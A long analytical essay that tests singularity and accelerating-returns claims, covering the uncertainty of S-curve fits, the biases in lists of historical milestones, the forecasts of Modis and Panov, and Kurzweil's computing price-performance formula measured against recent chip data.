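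The estimates improve quickly once the data cover more of the curve. Debecker and Modis's *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (1994) reports about 35,000 fits to simulated data. If the data cover at least half of the S-curve and each point is accurate to within 10 percent, the error in the ceiling is below 20 percent with 90 percent confidence. Modis's *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (2007) gives 95 percent confidence for nearly the same case. He put the error at up to 75 percent in either direction for a curve fitted to two thousand years of world population, which covered only the beginning of the S.

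These figures are useful, but they hold only if the process is logistic. They measure the effect of noise and leave out the risk of choosing the wrong curve. A forecaster also cannot tell whether the data cover half of the S-curve without already knowing roughly where the ceiling is.

Early fits also tend to put the ceiling too low. Modis, who by 2007 had fitted two or three S-curves a day for 22 years, found that all fitting programs are biased towards a low ceiling. To compensate, he makes several fits with different weights on the data and keeps the one with the highest ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues observed that early estimates of the ceiling drift towards twice the current level, and that the estimated midpoint falls close to the date of the forecast. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Others have since kept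 predicting an imminent peak, but production has kept rising.

The same pattern may appear in a recent fit to the length of tasks that AI models can complete. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) used models released up to November 2025 and estimated the S-curve's midpoint at June 2025. They accept that continued exponential growth is plausible and that data alone cannot rule out either curve.

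A close fit to past data does not rule out the problem. *Asymptotic estimates of SARS-CoV-2 infection counts and their sensitivity to stochastic perturbation* describes logistic fits to the French epidemic of March 2020. The fits changed more when the researchers dropped the latest days of data than when they dropped the earliest, yet R², the usual measure of how well a curve matches its data, stayed above 0.99 throughout.

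### The missing knee

If nobody can find the ceiling early, it is tempting to look for the other landmark, Kurzweil's "knee". But an exponential has none, since a shift of s years only rescales it:

e^(r(t + s)) = e^(rs) · e^(rt).

On an ordinary graph just tall enough for its last value, a quantity that doubles every ten years always reaches a tenth of the graph's height about 33 years before the right-hand edge. Growth therefore seems to take off around 1867 if the graph ends in 1900, and around 1967 if it ends in 2000.

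*The Singularity Is Always Near*, a 2006 essay by Kevin Kelly in The Technium, builds a general objection on this. Whenever someone draws the graph, the steep part falls at about the present, so people at any time in the past could have announced that the singularity was imminent. Kelly later added plots by Philip Winston that extend the same curve ten years at a time. With each extension, the stretch that had looked vertical looks flat.

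Kelly also applied the argument to Kurzweil's chart of historical milestones. Both axes of that chart are logarithmic, and the time axis counts years before the present. The journalist Kevin Drum had extended its straight line to the present, where the gap between milestones shrinks to nothing, which seemed to put the singularity in the present. Kelly pointed out that Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the same chart in 1800 with the same result. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) agreed that extending such a line is not valid, and said he had used the chart only to show that acceleration had occurred. Kelly's objection therefore succeeds against anyone who reads a date off the steep part of a plot.

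The objection that an exponential curve looks the same at every stage fails against a forecast with a fixed threshold. Kurzweil noted that when the Arpanet, the internet's forerunner, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000 in three doublings, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later, three doublings took the network from 10 million nodes to 80 million, and although the curve looked the same, the consequences were much greater. A quantity that starts at x₀ and grows exponentially at rate r reaches a level L after ln(L/x₀)/r years. If it is 1 today and doubles every year, it will pass 1,000 in ten years. Someone who repeats the calculation five years from now will start from 32 and predict the same date.

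Such a forecast doesn't require knowing the exact ceiling, but growth must still continue until the threshold. In this example, an S-curve with a ceiling of 2,000 would pass 1,000 only about a year late, and one with a ceiling of 1,100 would pass it between three and four years late. One with a ceiling of 900 would never reach it. The forecast is accurate only if the ceiling is comfortably above the threshold, and early data cannot show that either.

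Kelly's objection also fails for hyperbolic growth, which some researchers have found in the long record of world population. A quantity x that grows hyperbolically becomes infinite at a fixed date, because its reciprocal 1/x falls in a straight line to zero. If x is 1, 2 and 4 in years 0, 10 and 15, the reciprocals are 1, 0.5 and 0.25, and the line reaches zero in year 20. Observers in years 10 and 15 would both calculate the same date.

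That date need not be a literal forecast. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) examines a hyperbolic model of AI systems that speed up AI research. The model's creators treat the date when it reaches infinity as the point where it breaks down. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) adds that a hyperbola may turn out to be the start of a larger S-curve. Because the hyperbola rises so far in so little time, it could still describe a very large range of capabilities before it failed.

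Early data also make it hard to tell a hyperbola from an exponential. If both start at the same level and growth rate, they are still only about 6 percent apart 30 percent of the way to the date when the hyperbola becomes infinite.

### Chains of S-curves

In *One Half an Argument* (2001), Kurzweil wrote that the more computers he added to his graphs, the more clearly he saw a cascade of S-curves, which in his view adds up to a continuing exponential. Modis answers that the cascade itself has a ceiling. He gives two examples of small S-curves that together formed a larger one: the discovery of the stable chemical elements, which took three centuries and went through four phases of growth, and the building of Italy's railways, which came in three waves. He also expects a lull between one S-curve and the next.

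A chain of paradigms can produce either an exponential or an S-curve, depending on how much each paradigm improves performance and how long it lasts. If a paradigm multiplies performance by f in T years, performance grows at an average rate of (ln f)/T. Five paradigms that each bring a hundredfold gain in twenty years produce an exponential with a doubling time of about three years. If later paradigms still last twenty years but bring gains of fifty, twenty and five times, growth slows and performance bends towards a ceiling. Ge and colleagues proved that a product of several S-curves with evenly spaced midpoints grows exponentially until the first midpoint. Growth then slows as one component after another levels off, and the product flattens out after the last, so exponential growth continues only if new components keep arriving.

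Kurzweil and Modis draw opposite conclusions from shortening paradigms. Kurzweil regards them as evidence of acceleration. In Modis's model, the steps of a chain lengthen until the middle of the large S-curve and then shorten, so shorter life cycles in a mature industry mean that it is nearing its limit. Modis applied this model to Microsoft's operating systems. Windows Vista had lasted 57 percent as long as Windows XP, and Windows 7 would last 53 percent as long if its successor came out in 2012. He concluded that the technology would by then be 69 to 80 percent exhausted. But the length of the steps alone can't show whether growth is exponential or S-shaped. In Modis's model the late steps also become smaller, so one would have to measure how much each paradigm added.

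In a reply published with Modis's chapter, Kurzweil calls the larger S-curve irrelevant. He points to more than a century of growth in computing across five paradigms, and he puts the physical limits trillions of times above the present level. Both men accept that there is a ceiling, so their dispute is about its height. We can't tell from past growth whether the ceiling is as high as Kurzweil thinks or much lower. At a trillionth of its ceiling, a logistic curve lags the exponential by one part in a trillion. If computing were going to stop at only a hundred times its present level, it would so far have fallen just 1 percent behind. By Kurzweil's count, a new computing paradigm has taken over four times when the old one ran out, which is encouraging, but four cases are a small sample for predicting a fifth.

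If a forecast puts the ceiling only slightly above the present level, growth can soon pass that ceiling and prove the forecast wrong. Modis's 2012 chapter contains two such forecasts.

### Modis's forecasts for the internet and the US economy

Modis wrote that the internet boom was over for the time being. He thought internet use had reached its ceiling in the United States, at 72 percent of the population, and would not rise much above 67 percent in the European Union. He expected it to grow in the rest of the world from 18 percent to a ceiling of 33 percent within ten years. He also expected a second wave once countries such as China and India had the infrastructure, but only after about a decade of slow growth.

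According to official figures in *Measuring digital development* (2025), by the United Nations' telecommunications agency (ITU), 6 billion people, or 74 percent of the world's population, use the internet and 2.2 billion do not. The United States and the European Union together have about 800 million inhabitants. Even if all of them are online, 5.2 billion of the other 7.4 billion people are too. That is 70 percent, more than twice Modis's ceiling. ITU says that the number of users has grown by nearly 45 percent since 2019, which implies about 4.1 billion in that year. The same calculation gives at least 47 percent outside the United States and the European Union, so Modis's forecast had failed well before its ten years were up. Of ITU's regions, only Africa, at 36 percent, is still near the level he forecast.

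Modis was right to choose an S-curve, since a share of the population cannot pass 100 percent and ITU describes progress as slowing. But he set the ceiling far too low, an error he had warned about in 2007. His error does not support Kurzweil's case, because Kurzweil said in his reply that the number of people doing anything will obviously saturate, and that a proper measure of communications would count bits, or bits per unit of money.

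Modis based his forecast for the American economy on a fit to inflation-adjusted gross domestic product (GDP). By the statistical test he used, an S-curve fitted about three times better than an exponential and had almost reached its midpoint. He wrote that growth would progressively slow from 2013 onwards. A midpoint in 2013 implies a ceiling at twice that year's output, and early fits tend to drift towards a ceiling of twice the latest value in the data.

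After the midpoint of a logistic curve, the yearly increase in dollars shrinks. If growth was 2.5 percent a year at the midpoint, it should have fallen to about 1.8 percent by 2024. In figures from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, growth averaged about 2.5 percent a year both from 2013 to 2018 and from 2019 to 2024. At a steady percentage rate, the yearly increase in dollars keeps growing, so the slowdown has not appeared. This is weaker evidence than the internet figures, because the pandemic recession and recovery moved growth by much more than the change Modis predicted.

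He had a point about the past, however. The American economy grew roughly 3.5 percent a year in the second half of the twentieth century, so a single exponential describes the whole record poorly. Kurzweil replied that GDP has nothing to do with his thesis, although his 2005 book includes a graph of GDP with an exponential trend.

Other forecasts by Modis turned out better. From data up to 1988, he projected that AIDS would level off at about 2.3 percent of all deaths in the United States, while others feared for the survival of the species. By his account, later data confirmed the curve, which was essentially complete by 1995. His forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates was 18 percent too low after ten years, within his stated margin of error. But Modis had made between 15,000 and 20,000 fits by 2007, so a handful of hits and misses is weak evidence of how often the method works.

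## Lists of historical milestones

Kurzweil's evidence that history as a whole is accelerating comes mainly from lists of major events, which crowd together towards the present. His best-known chart of them, "Countdown to Singularity" in *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005), plots just over twenty events that he chose himself. The horizontal axis shows how many years ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next one. Both axes are logarithmic. The points lie close to a straight line from the origin of life, two billion years before the next event, to the personal computer, fourteen years before the World Wide Web.

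The chart's source list, *Chart Countdown to Singularity*, cites fossil studies and reference books for the dates but gives no rule for choosing the events. Kurzweil anticipated the objection that he had picked events to fit the line, so he added a chart combining fifteen lists by other people and institutions, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, the Encyclopaedia Britannica and the American Museum of Natural History. Those points scatter more widely but follow the same slope. Another chart shows 28 "canonical milestones" that Modis distilled from thirteen such lists. Kurzweil concluded that the acceleration doesn't depend on his selection, but the list makers may all share a habit in choosing events that produces the same line.

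### How a list can produce the line

Suppose that a list contains one event from 10⁹ years ago, one from 10⁸ years ago, one from 10⁷ years ago, and so on. The gap after the first event is 10⁹ − 10⁸ years, or 0.9 × 10⁹. The gap after the second is 0.9 × 10⁸. Every gap is 0.9 times the event's age, and taking logarithms gives

log(gap) = log(age) + log 0.9,

which is a straight line with a slope of 1. The calculation doesn't depend on what the events are or on the year in which someone draws up the list. A blog post, *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006), derives the general rule. If a list maker spreads events evenly along a logarithmic timeline, each gap is a fixed fraction of the event's age. When each event is half as old as the one before, for example, the fraction is one half.

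A list that covers billions of years will almost inevitably produce a pattern like this. The gap between one event and the next can't be longer than the first event's age, because the next event has already happened. Most gaps can't be a tiny fraction of that age either, because about twenty events have to cover eight or nine powers of ten, which leaves only two or three events for each. On a logarithmic chart of that range, doubling a gap moves its point by only about 3 percent of the chart's height.

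If the list had one event every twenty years, the points would lie on a horizontal line. A slope of 1 therefore shows that the listed events are sparser further back in time, but not whether fewer important things happened long ago or the list maker left more of them out.

*A Cute Gimmick* (2006), a blogger's critique of Kurzweil's chart, lists milestones as seen from 1906. The table shows that list next to the end of Modis's, which counts back from 2000.

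| Event | Age in years | Years to next event | Gap as share of age |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Counting from 1906* | | | |
| Printing press | 450 | 250 | 56% |
| Steam engine | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| Railway | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Telegraph | 70 | 40 | 57% |
| Telephone | 30 | 18 | 60% |
| Radio | 12 | – | – |
| *Counting from 2000* | | | |
| Renaissance, printing press | 539 | 314 | 58% |
| Industrial revolution | 225 | 125 | 56% |
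| Modern physics, electricity, cars | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| DNA, transistor, nuclear energy | 50 | 45 | 90% |
| Internet, human genome | 5 | – | – |

Milestones in the two lists become sparser at much the same rate further back in time, though the lists end almost a century apart. Each of the earlier list's four inventions from the century before 1906 is either merged into another entry or missing in the later list. The blogger joked that a reader in 1906 would have expected humans to transcend biology around 1945.

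### Memory, ancestry and lumping

In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested that lists thin out like this because people and history books give equal room to ever longer stretches of the past. The period from two to four lifetimes ago, for example, gets about as much space as the period from four to eight. He imagined a historian in 1525 looking back on Western printing (around 1444), Columbus's voyage 48 years later and the Reformation another 24 years after that. Since each interval is half the one before, this historian could have predicted that history would converge around 1540.

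Schmidhuber had found such a pattern himself. He matched turning points in human history to dates 512 lifetimes before 2040, then 256, 128 and so on down to one, counting a lifetime as 80 years. The dates matched within about 10 percent, but at sixteen lifetimes, or 1,280 years, that margin leaves a window of roughly 250 years for finding an important event. He advised readers to take the list with a grain of salt, because he was very interested in witnessing the convergence and, born in 1963, might not live long past 2040.

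The difficulty can be put in a formula. If r(a) is the rate at which important events happened a years ago and s(a) is the share of them that reaches the list, the list shows only the product:

m(a) = r(a) × s(a).

A steady rate of events and a memory that fades as 1/a give the same chart as a perfect memory and a rate that rises as 1/a, so no one can tell the two apart from a single list. Real acceleration surely accounts for part of the pattern, and *A Cute Gimmick* grants that technology has advanced faster recently than it did thousands of years ago. The blogger who worked out the logarithmic rule also thought that population growth could explain much of the speed-up over the last two thousand years. But the share of the slope that comes from real acceleration, rather than fading memory, remains unknown.

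The biologist PZ Myers objected on his blog to the biological part of the chart. Seven of Kurzweil's points are successively narrower groups that include humans, from mammals and primates down to *Homo sapiens sapiens*, and each group is necessarily younger than the one that contains it. Myers pointed out that the cow's lineage has similar divisions, so by this measure the cow's ancestors kept pace with ours for most of the chart. The milestones in a list of the cow's ancestors would also seem to come faster as the list approached the modern cow.

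Counting several events as one can straighten the line further. Kurzweil treats the telephone, electricity and radio as a single event. *A Cute Gimmick* argues that each was as revolutionary as the computer, and that plotting them separately, about fifteen years apart, would have broken the pattern. By that count, major inventions have arrived fairly steadily since the industrial revolution, one every fifteen to twenty years.

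Kevin Drum's extension of the line, which Kelly later used in *The Technium*, shows the role of the present in the chart. In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), Drum noticed that the chart stopped about thirty years before the book came out. He continued it to the previous month and found that "paradigm-busting inventions" should by then be arriving about a week apart. Kurzweil told Drum, as he later told Kelly, that nobody can validly extend such a line. He explained that a logarithmic scale of years before the present cannot show the future, so a forecast needs an ordinary time axis.

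Under this reply, Kurzweil did not predict weekly revolutions, but his chart can't be used as evidence for any date. The reply also doesn't explain why the line points to the present. If gaps are always about half an event's age, events must get closer together without limit just before whatever year the list maker calls "now". A real process could do that before one particular year, but not before each of 1525, 1906 and 2005.

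### Whether the lists are independent

Kurzweil's best argument is that many lists agree. If thirteen or fifteen people chose events separately and found the same acceleration, one person's taste can't be the cause. But the raw data in an appendix to Modis's *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002) make the agreement less impressive.

Modis supplied many of the dates himself, including the precise years for the lists from Sagan, the museum and the biochemist Paul Boyer. As a result, "first humans" (2.6 million years ago) and "widespread use of stone tools" (1.7 million years ago) appear in both Sagan's list and Boyer's with identical wording and dates. The thirteenth list is Modis's own, and he acknowledged that the other twelve had influenced it. He added it partly because Sagan's was the only other list that covered the twentieth century, and its calendar format made the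 recent dates unreliable. Evidence about the most recent period, which matters most for a forecast, therefore came largely from Modis.

The separate lists do not all show smooth acceleration either. The Britannica list has nine events between the arrival of plants on land, 420 million years ago, and the mass extinction of 66 million years ago. If gaps were proportional to age, they would have shrunk about sixfold over that time. Instead, the average gap grew from 35 million years in the first half of the sequence to 54 million in the second. Modis noticed this too, writing that important events came at a fairly constant rate for almost 800 million years, until around 20 million years ago.

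The canonical milestones look much smoother than the lists behind them. Modis's procedure tends to produce a straight line, in addition to any noise it removed, which was Kurzweil's explanation. Modis sorted 302 dates into time buckets that widen with age by a constant factor, chose their widths so that each would contain one cluster of events, and used the peak of each cluster as a milestone. Peaks from such buckets tend to lie a constant factor apart, which gives a slope of 1. In his final list, the gap after a milestone is usually close to half the milestone's age, and ranges from about a third to nine tenths of it.

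A list by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov has a better claim to independence. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, found that Panov and Modis had worked without knowing of each other and shared no sources. Most of Panov's sources were Russian, while all of Modis's were Western. Their lists also differ a good deal. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis has ten milestones and Panov seven, and few match closely. Yet the pace of milestones accelerates in almost the same way in both lists.

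Korotayev took this as a sign of a real regularity. But if a law determined when milestones occur, the two men should have agreed better on what the milestones were. They agree on the spacing but not on the events, as one would expect if the same habit had led both to spread their choices over the past in a similar way. Panov's milestones are mostly the beginnings of conventional periods, such as the Mesozoic, the Upper Palaeolithic and the Middle Ages, and scholars divide the recent past more finely because they know more about it. Using separate sources guards against copying but not against a bias that everyone living around 2000 shares.

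### Modis's forecasts from 2002 to 2026

Unlike Kurzweil, Modis used his milestones to make dated forecasts. He assumed that all of them were equally important, and he defined importance as the complexity that a milestone adds multiplied by the time until the next one. The complexity added by milestone i is then

ΔCᵢ = I / ΔTᵢ,

where I is the common importance and ΔTᵢ is the number of years to the next milestone. "Complexity" here is simply the inverse of the gap, so Modis had no separate measurement of it.

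Modis plotted these values against the milestones' numbers, 1 to 28, and fitted two curves. On the exponential curve, each milestone adds about twice as much complexity as the one before. The other curve is the bell-shaped growth rate of a logistic curve, where the gaps between milestones shrink until the midpoint and then lengthen. He reported confidence levels of 70 percent for the logistic fit and 30 percent for the exponential. These figures describe how compatible the data are with each curve, not how likely the curve is to be right, and neither is low enough to rule a curve out. The two curves differ only in the last few milestones, and Modis had set the error margins for the most recent of those arbitrarily.

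The exponential curve implied that within 25 years milestones would be only five days apart, which Modis thought contrary to common sense. He preferred the logistic curve and concluded that the rate of change had peaked around 1990.

In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change—An Update*, Modis (2020) checked the exponential and logistic forecasts. The exponential curve had predicted milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but he wrote that "we have seen none". The logistic curve put the next milestone around 2033, and he suggested that it might be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. He took the result as confirmation that the concept of a Singularity was unnecessary.

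Five years later, in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) did identify a new milestone, the emergence of AI in 2023, which he considers comparable in importance to the internet, the transistor and the printing press. He rebuilds his list with 14 milestones, from the domestication of fire to AI, and expects the next around 2050 to 2052. In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, Modis (2026) keeps the date of about 2050 and argues that the complexity of society may now be at its peak.

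| Year of paper | Exponential curve | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 2013, 2020, 2023 | 2038, 2083, 2152 |
| 2020 | 2008, 2015, 2018 | 2033 |
| 2025 | – | 2050–2052, 2085–2092, 2142–2163 |
| 2026 | – | about 2050 |

The 2020 dates for the next milestone are five years earlier than the 2002 dates because they are counted from a different year. The fitted gap to the next milestone was 38 years on the logistic curve and 13.4 years on the exponential. In 2002 Modis added these gaps to 2000, although his own definition requires counting from the last milestone, the internet, which he dated to 1995.

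If AI arrived in 2023, it came 28 years after the internet. The logistic curve predicted a gap of 38 years, and the exponential curve predicted less than 14. The logistic curve, which the sceptic Modis preferred, was therefore closer. He had also named AI in advance as a candidate for the next milestone, so his forecast was a modest success.

However, the result depends on decisions he made after the event. He dates a milestone to when society began to feel its impact, which is reasonable but leaves room for judgement. If he had dated AI to 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests by wide margins, the gap would have been 17 years, and the exponential curve would have come closer. A determined defender could also make the exponential dates of 2002 look good, since AI fits 2023, and deep learning could be nominated for 2013 and the mRNA vaccines for 2020.

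The contents of a milestone can also change. In the 2026 table, the last milestone has become "Artificial Intelligence, big data, social media". Social media and big data spread during years in which Modis, writing in 2020, had seen no milestone. In 2012 he had used Facebook to illustrate recency bias. Someone had told him that Facebook was as important as the internet, and he wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed. He added that fading memory "by itself would suffice to explain the exponential pattern of our milestones".

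Modis repeated that passage in 2025 and answered that the most important milestones are likely to survive the passage of time. He added that his forecasts depend mostly on milestones since the Renaissance, a period too short for people to have forgotten any. This is plausible as a reply about forgetting, but it doesn't address lumping. His milestone for modern physics is the most spread-out cluster in his data. It combines 19 entries, including electricity, the telephone, the aeroplane and the First World War, while the internet and AI count as two separate milestones despite being only 28 years apart.

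His newer data are no more independent than his older data. ChatGPT generated one list of 25 milestones, which he checked and edited. He also wrote to more than a hundred Nobel laureates. Two laureates and two other scientists contributed, but they saw his list first and added only one or two items each.

The supposed peak has also moved, from around 1990 in the 2002 fit to about 2016 in the 2025 fit, which places it three quarters of the way from the internet to AI. S-curve fits to unfinished growth often put the midpoint close to the date of the forecast, so Modis's finding that we are living at the peak may be due more to the method than to history.

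### The hyperbola of Panov and Korotayev

Kurzweil calls the acceleration in his charts exponential, but a line with a slope of 1 on these axes describes a hyperbola. If each gap is half the time remaining until some date, the rate of events becomes infinite at that date. Panov made this easier to see by plotting the number of milestones per year, which is one divided by the gap. Korotayev applied the method to both lists and fitted the curve

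y = C / (T − t)^β,

where y is the rate of milestones in year t and T is the year in which the curve reaches infinity. For Modis's canonical milestones he found T = 2029, C = 2.05 and β = 1.003. For Panov's list he found T = 2027, C = 1.89 and β = 1.01. The fits had an R² of 0.999, and Korotayev was astonished that two different lists gave such similar results.

With β so close to 1, each gap in the first equation is (T − t)/2.05, or slightly less than half the time left until 2029. This is the logarithmic rule again, with ages counted from 2029 instead of 2000. A list that has fewer old events because memory of them fades would give the same hyperbola, with T near the year the list was compiled, so the close fit can't show that the acceleration is real. An R² near 1 is also easy to get because the ages span more than eight powers of ten. Even if the gaps typically missed the line by a factor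 of two, R² would still be about 0.99.

The estimate of T depends on very few milestones, those of the last few centuries. For an event 10,000 years ago, moving T from 2000 to 2029 changes the time between the event and T by only 0.3 percent, and for an event a billion years ago the change is negligible. In Modis's list, T depends mostly on the 45-year gap between 1950 and 1995, which is nearly twice as long as the rule would allow if ages were counted from 2000. Panov had calculated 2004 for his own list by a different technique, and another Russian researcher, Sergey Grinchenko, got 1981 from a similar series. The near-agreement on 2027 and 2029 is therefore less striking than it looks.

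Korotayev reads 2029 as an inflection point, not the date of a burst of technology, and believes the slowdown began decades earlier, much as world population growth left its hyperbolic path in the early 1970s. Milestones since 1995 are consistent with a slowdown. His equation, applied step by step from that year, would put new ones around 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2027, but Modis counts only AI. The count again depends on Modis's judgement, though, and a defender of the hyperbola could name other candidates.

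### What a fair test would need

A fair test would set the selection rules before anyone drew up a list. The rules would state how important an event must be, when related inventions count as one event, and whether to date an event by the first working version or by widespread use. The raters should not know what the test is for, and should work separately so that the organisers can measure how much they disagree. The lists should also have no set length. Modis and Boyer each answered a request for the 25 most significant milestones, and a list of fixed length can't show that the total number of important events is rising.

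Comparing lists from different periods could distinguish real acceleration from the fading of older inventions from memory. Raters could apply the same rules to reference works from 1900 and 2000, counting only inventions that were 50 to 100 years old when each work appeared. Both sets would have had the same time to fade, so the effect of memory should largely cancel. If the older work yielded 20 inventions and the newer one 40, the rate would have doubled in a century. If the rate had doubled every decade, as Kurzweil claims it now does, the newer work would have yielded about 20,000.

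Testing Modis's forecast for 2050 also requires setting similar rules now. If a panel agreed today on what would count as equal to the internet or AI, and on who would judge, two more such milestones before 2040 would be strong evidence against his curve. The absence of any before 2050 would be equally strong evidence against the claim that such events arrive ever faster.

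## The price-performance of computing

The price-performance of computing is the easiest part of the law to check. Anyone with a price list and a specification sheet can work out how many calculations per second a dollar buys, without a panel of judges. Kurzweil has also published a model of that quantity, a formula fitted to its history, and dates derived from the formula.

### Kurzweil's model

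The model links the computing power that a fixed sum buys (V) to the world's knowledge of how to build computers (W). Kurzweil assumes that power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge in turn grows in proportion to power:

V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V, so dW/dt = c₁c₂W.

Both quantities then grow exponentially at a constant rate. For his second feedback loop, he adds exponentially growing spending on computing, N, and lets knowledge grow in proportion to power times spending:

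N = c₃e^(c₄t) and dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t)·W.

Dividing by W shows that the growth rate is c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t), which itself rises exponentially. Integrating gives

V = A·exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)·e^(c₄t)],

where A is a constant. This is a double exponential, as Kurzweil says.

The solution printed in Kurzweil's 2001 essay, V = a·(b^(ct))^(dt), simplifies to a·b^(cdt²), which is the exponential of a quadratic rather than a double exponential. Its growth rate rises linearly. If the rate doubles between year 50 and year 100, it doubles again by year 200 on this curve, but by year 150 on a double exponential. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, gives the correct solution. The error did not affect his forecasts, because they come from a separately fitted double exponential.

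In the appendix, Kurzweil also derives the double exponential from the equation dW/dt = W + W ln W. He explains the W ln W term as a network effect, in which each piece of knowledge becomes more useful as the total grows. But he chose the term because past trends "match a double exponential process", so this derivation adds no independent support. He rejects dW/dt = W², which would reach infinity at a finite date, because finite matter and energy could hardly hold infinite knowledge.

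Together, the model and the fitted formula imply implausibly slow growth in spending. In the model, the growth rate is proportional to spending. In the formula, the growth rate rises 3.4-fold per century, so spending on computing should have grown by only 1.2 percent a year. The appendix puts that spending at about a trillion dollars a year in 2005, which implies roughly 294 billion in 1905. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus 2007) estimates that manufacturers produced 120,000 calculating machines between 1901 and 1910, or 12,000 a year. At that level of spending, each machine would have cost about 24.5 million dollars. Spending must have grown much faster than 1.2 percent a year, so if the formula is right about the growth rate, extra spending raises that rate far less than the model assumes.

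### The formula against the record

Kurzweil's formula, 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11), gives these values in constant dollars:

| Year | Calculations per second per $1,000 | Doubling time in years |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 2000 | 2.5 × 10⁹ | 1.2 |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 0.9 |
| 2049 | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | 0.7 |

The formula describes the early data well. Its doubling time averages 2.8 years from 1910 to 1950 and 2.0 years from 1950 to 1966, close to the three and two years that Kurzweil found for those periods from his 49 machines.

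Kurzweil's formula failed after 2000. According to *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025), an essay written for the twentieth anniversary of his 2005 book, the data in his 2024 book fall two orders of magnitude short of the 10¹⁶ forecast for 2023. Kurzweil himself gives a similar figure in *AI escape velocity*, a Bessemer Venture Partners interview, where he says the latest machine on his chart, a Google computer, performs 130 billion calculations per second per constant dollar. That is 1.3 × 10¹⁴ for 1,000 dollars, about one-eightieth of the formula's figure. Inflation explains a little of the gap. If the formula uses dollars from about 2000, each worth about 1.77 dollars in 2023, the shortfall drops to a little under 50-fold.

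In the Science Friday interview *'The Singularity Is Nearer,' Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), Kurzweil says the same chart starts at 0.000007 calculations per second per dollar in 1939. Growth from there to 130 billion takes 54 doublings in 84 years, or one every 1.55 years. He also mentions a 75-quadrillionfold increase, but these figures give about 19 quadrillion. The larger number may come from a newer Nvidia chip, which he puts at half a trillion calculations per second in his 2024 TED talk, according to a transcript in The Singju Post. The formula's value for 2024 is about 46 times even that chip's figure.

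The research group Epoch AI has more recent data. Its *Chip performance per dollar* covers 24 kinds of AI chip sold between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025. It weights each chip by spending and measures performance as operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. Performance per inflation-adjusted dollar rose by 49 percent a year, doubling every 1.7 years (90 percent confidence interval: 1.4 to 2.3 years). In total it rose about 2.5-fold, while Kurzweil's formula implies more than eightfold growth over the same period.

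Performance per dollar grew only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Growth in the second period alone could be mistaken for a return to the rate Kurzweil's formula predicts, so a longer comparison is more reliable. By Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia's GB300 is 37 times more cost-effective than its P100 was at launch in 2016. That is again a doubling about every 1.7 years, whereas the formula implies nearly 800-fold growth from 2016 to 2025.

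Epoch AI's figures also allow a rough test of the model's mechanism. Quarterly spending on these chips rose from about 3.8 billion dollars to 60 billion in under three years. If the growth rate of price-performance were proportional to that spending, it would also have risen about sixteenfold, but no rise close to that has appeared. The test is rough because spending on computing as a whole rose much less and research takes time to produce results.

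*Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, defends the double exponential. It argues that studies of recent years cover only one paradigm, the graphics chip, as it flattens out, and that nobody should bet against a curve that has held for 123 years. As evidence, the post adds a 270-dollar AMD graphics card to Kurzweil's chart and reports that the card is on trend. But the card delivers about 8 × 10¹³ calculations per second per 1,000 dollars, and the formula predicts over 130 times as much. On a chart covering some twenty powers of ten, that gap takes up only about a tenth of the height and is easy to overlook.

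The post makes a testable forecast that computing should become roughly 1,000 times cheaper by 2030 if progress is double exponential, and ten times cheaper if it is an ordinary exponential. At a steady pace, the double exponential would have required a 15-fold gain over the period Epoch AI studied, and the ordinary exponential a 2.5-fold gain. The ordinary exponential has matched the data almost exactly so far.

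### What the slower rate does to the dates

Kurzweil estimates that the human brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second and that all human brains together perform 2 × 10²⁶. The table compares his dates for reaching these levels with projections that start from Epoch AI's average price-performance for the end of 2025, counted in 8-bit operations, and double it every 1.7 years.

| What the money buys | Kurzweil's date | At a steady 1.7-year doubling |
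|---|---|---|
| One brain for $1,000 | 2023 | 2037 |
| One brain for one cent | 2037 | 2066 |
| All human brains for $1,000 | 2049 | 2094 |
| All human brains for one cent | 2059 | 2122 |

Starting from the most cost-effective chip instead of the average brings each date forward by only two or three years. The first date slips by 14 years and the last by 63, because the formula's later dates depend more on a rising growth rate.

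The rising rate also made Kurzweil's dates seem insensitive to his estimate of the brain's computing capacity. The 2005 appendix halves that estimate to 10¹⁶ calculations per second and mentions that a detailed simulation of every neuron might need 10¹⁹. Under his formula, that thousandfold increase delays the date by nearly nine years, whereas with a steady doubling every 1.7 years the delay would be 17 years. A lower threshold makes a date easier to keep when hardware falls behind, and by 2024 Kurzweil was telling Science Friday that about a trillion calculations per second would match what humans can do. If he meant the total, that is 20,000 times less than his 2001 estimate. If he meant a trillion per dollar, the total for 1,000 dollars is still 20 times less.

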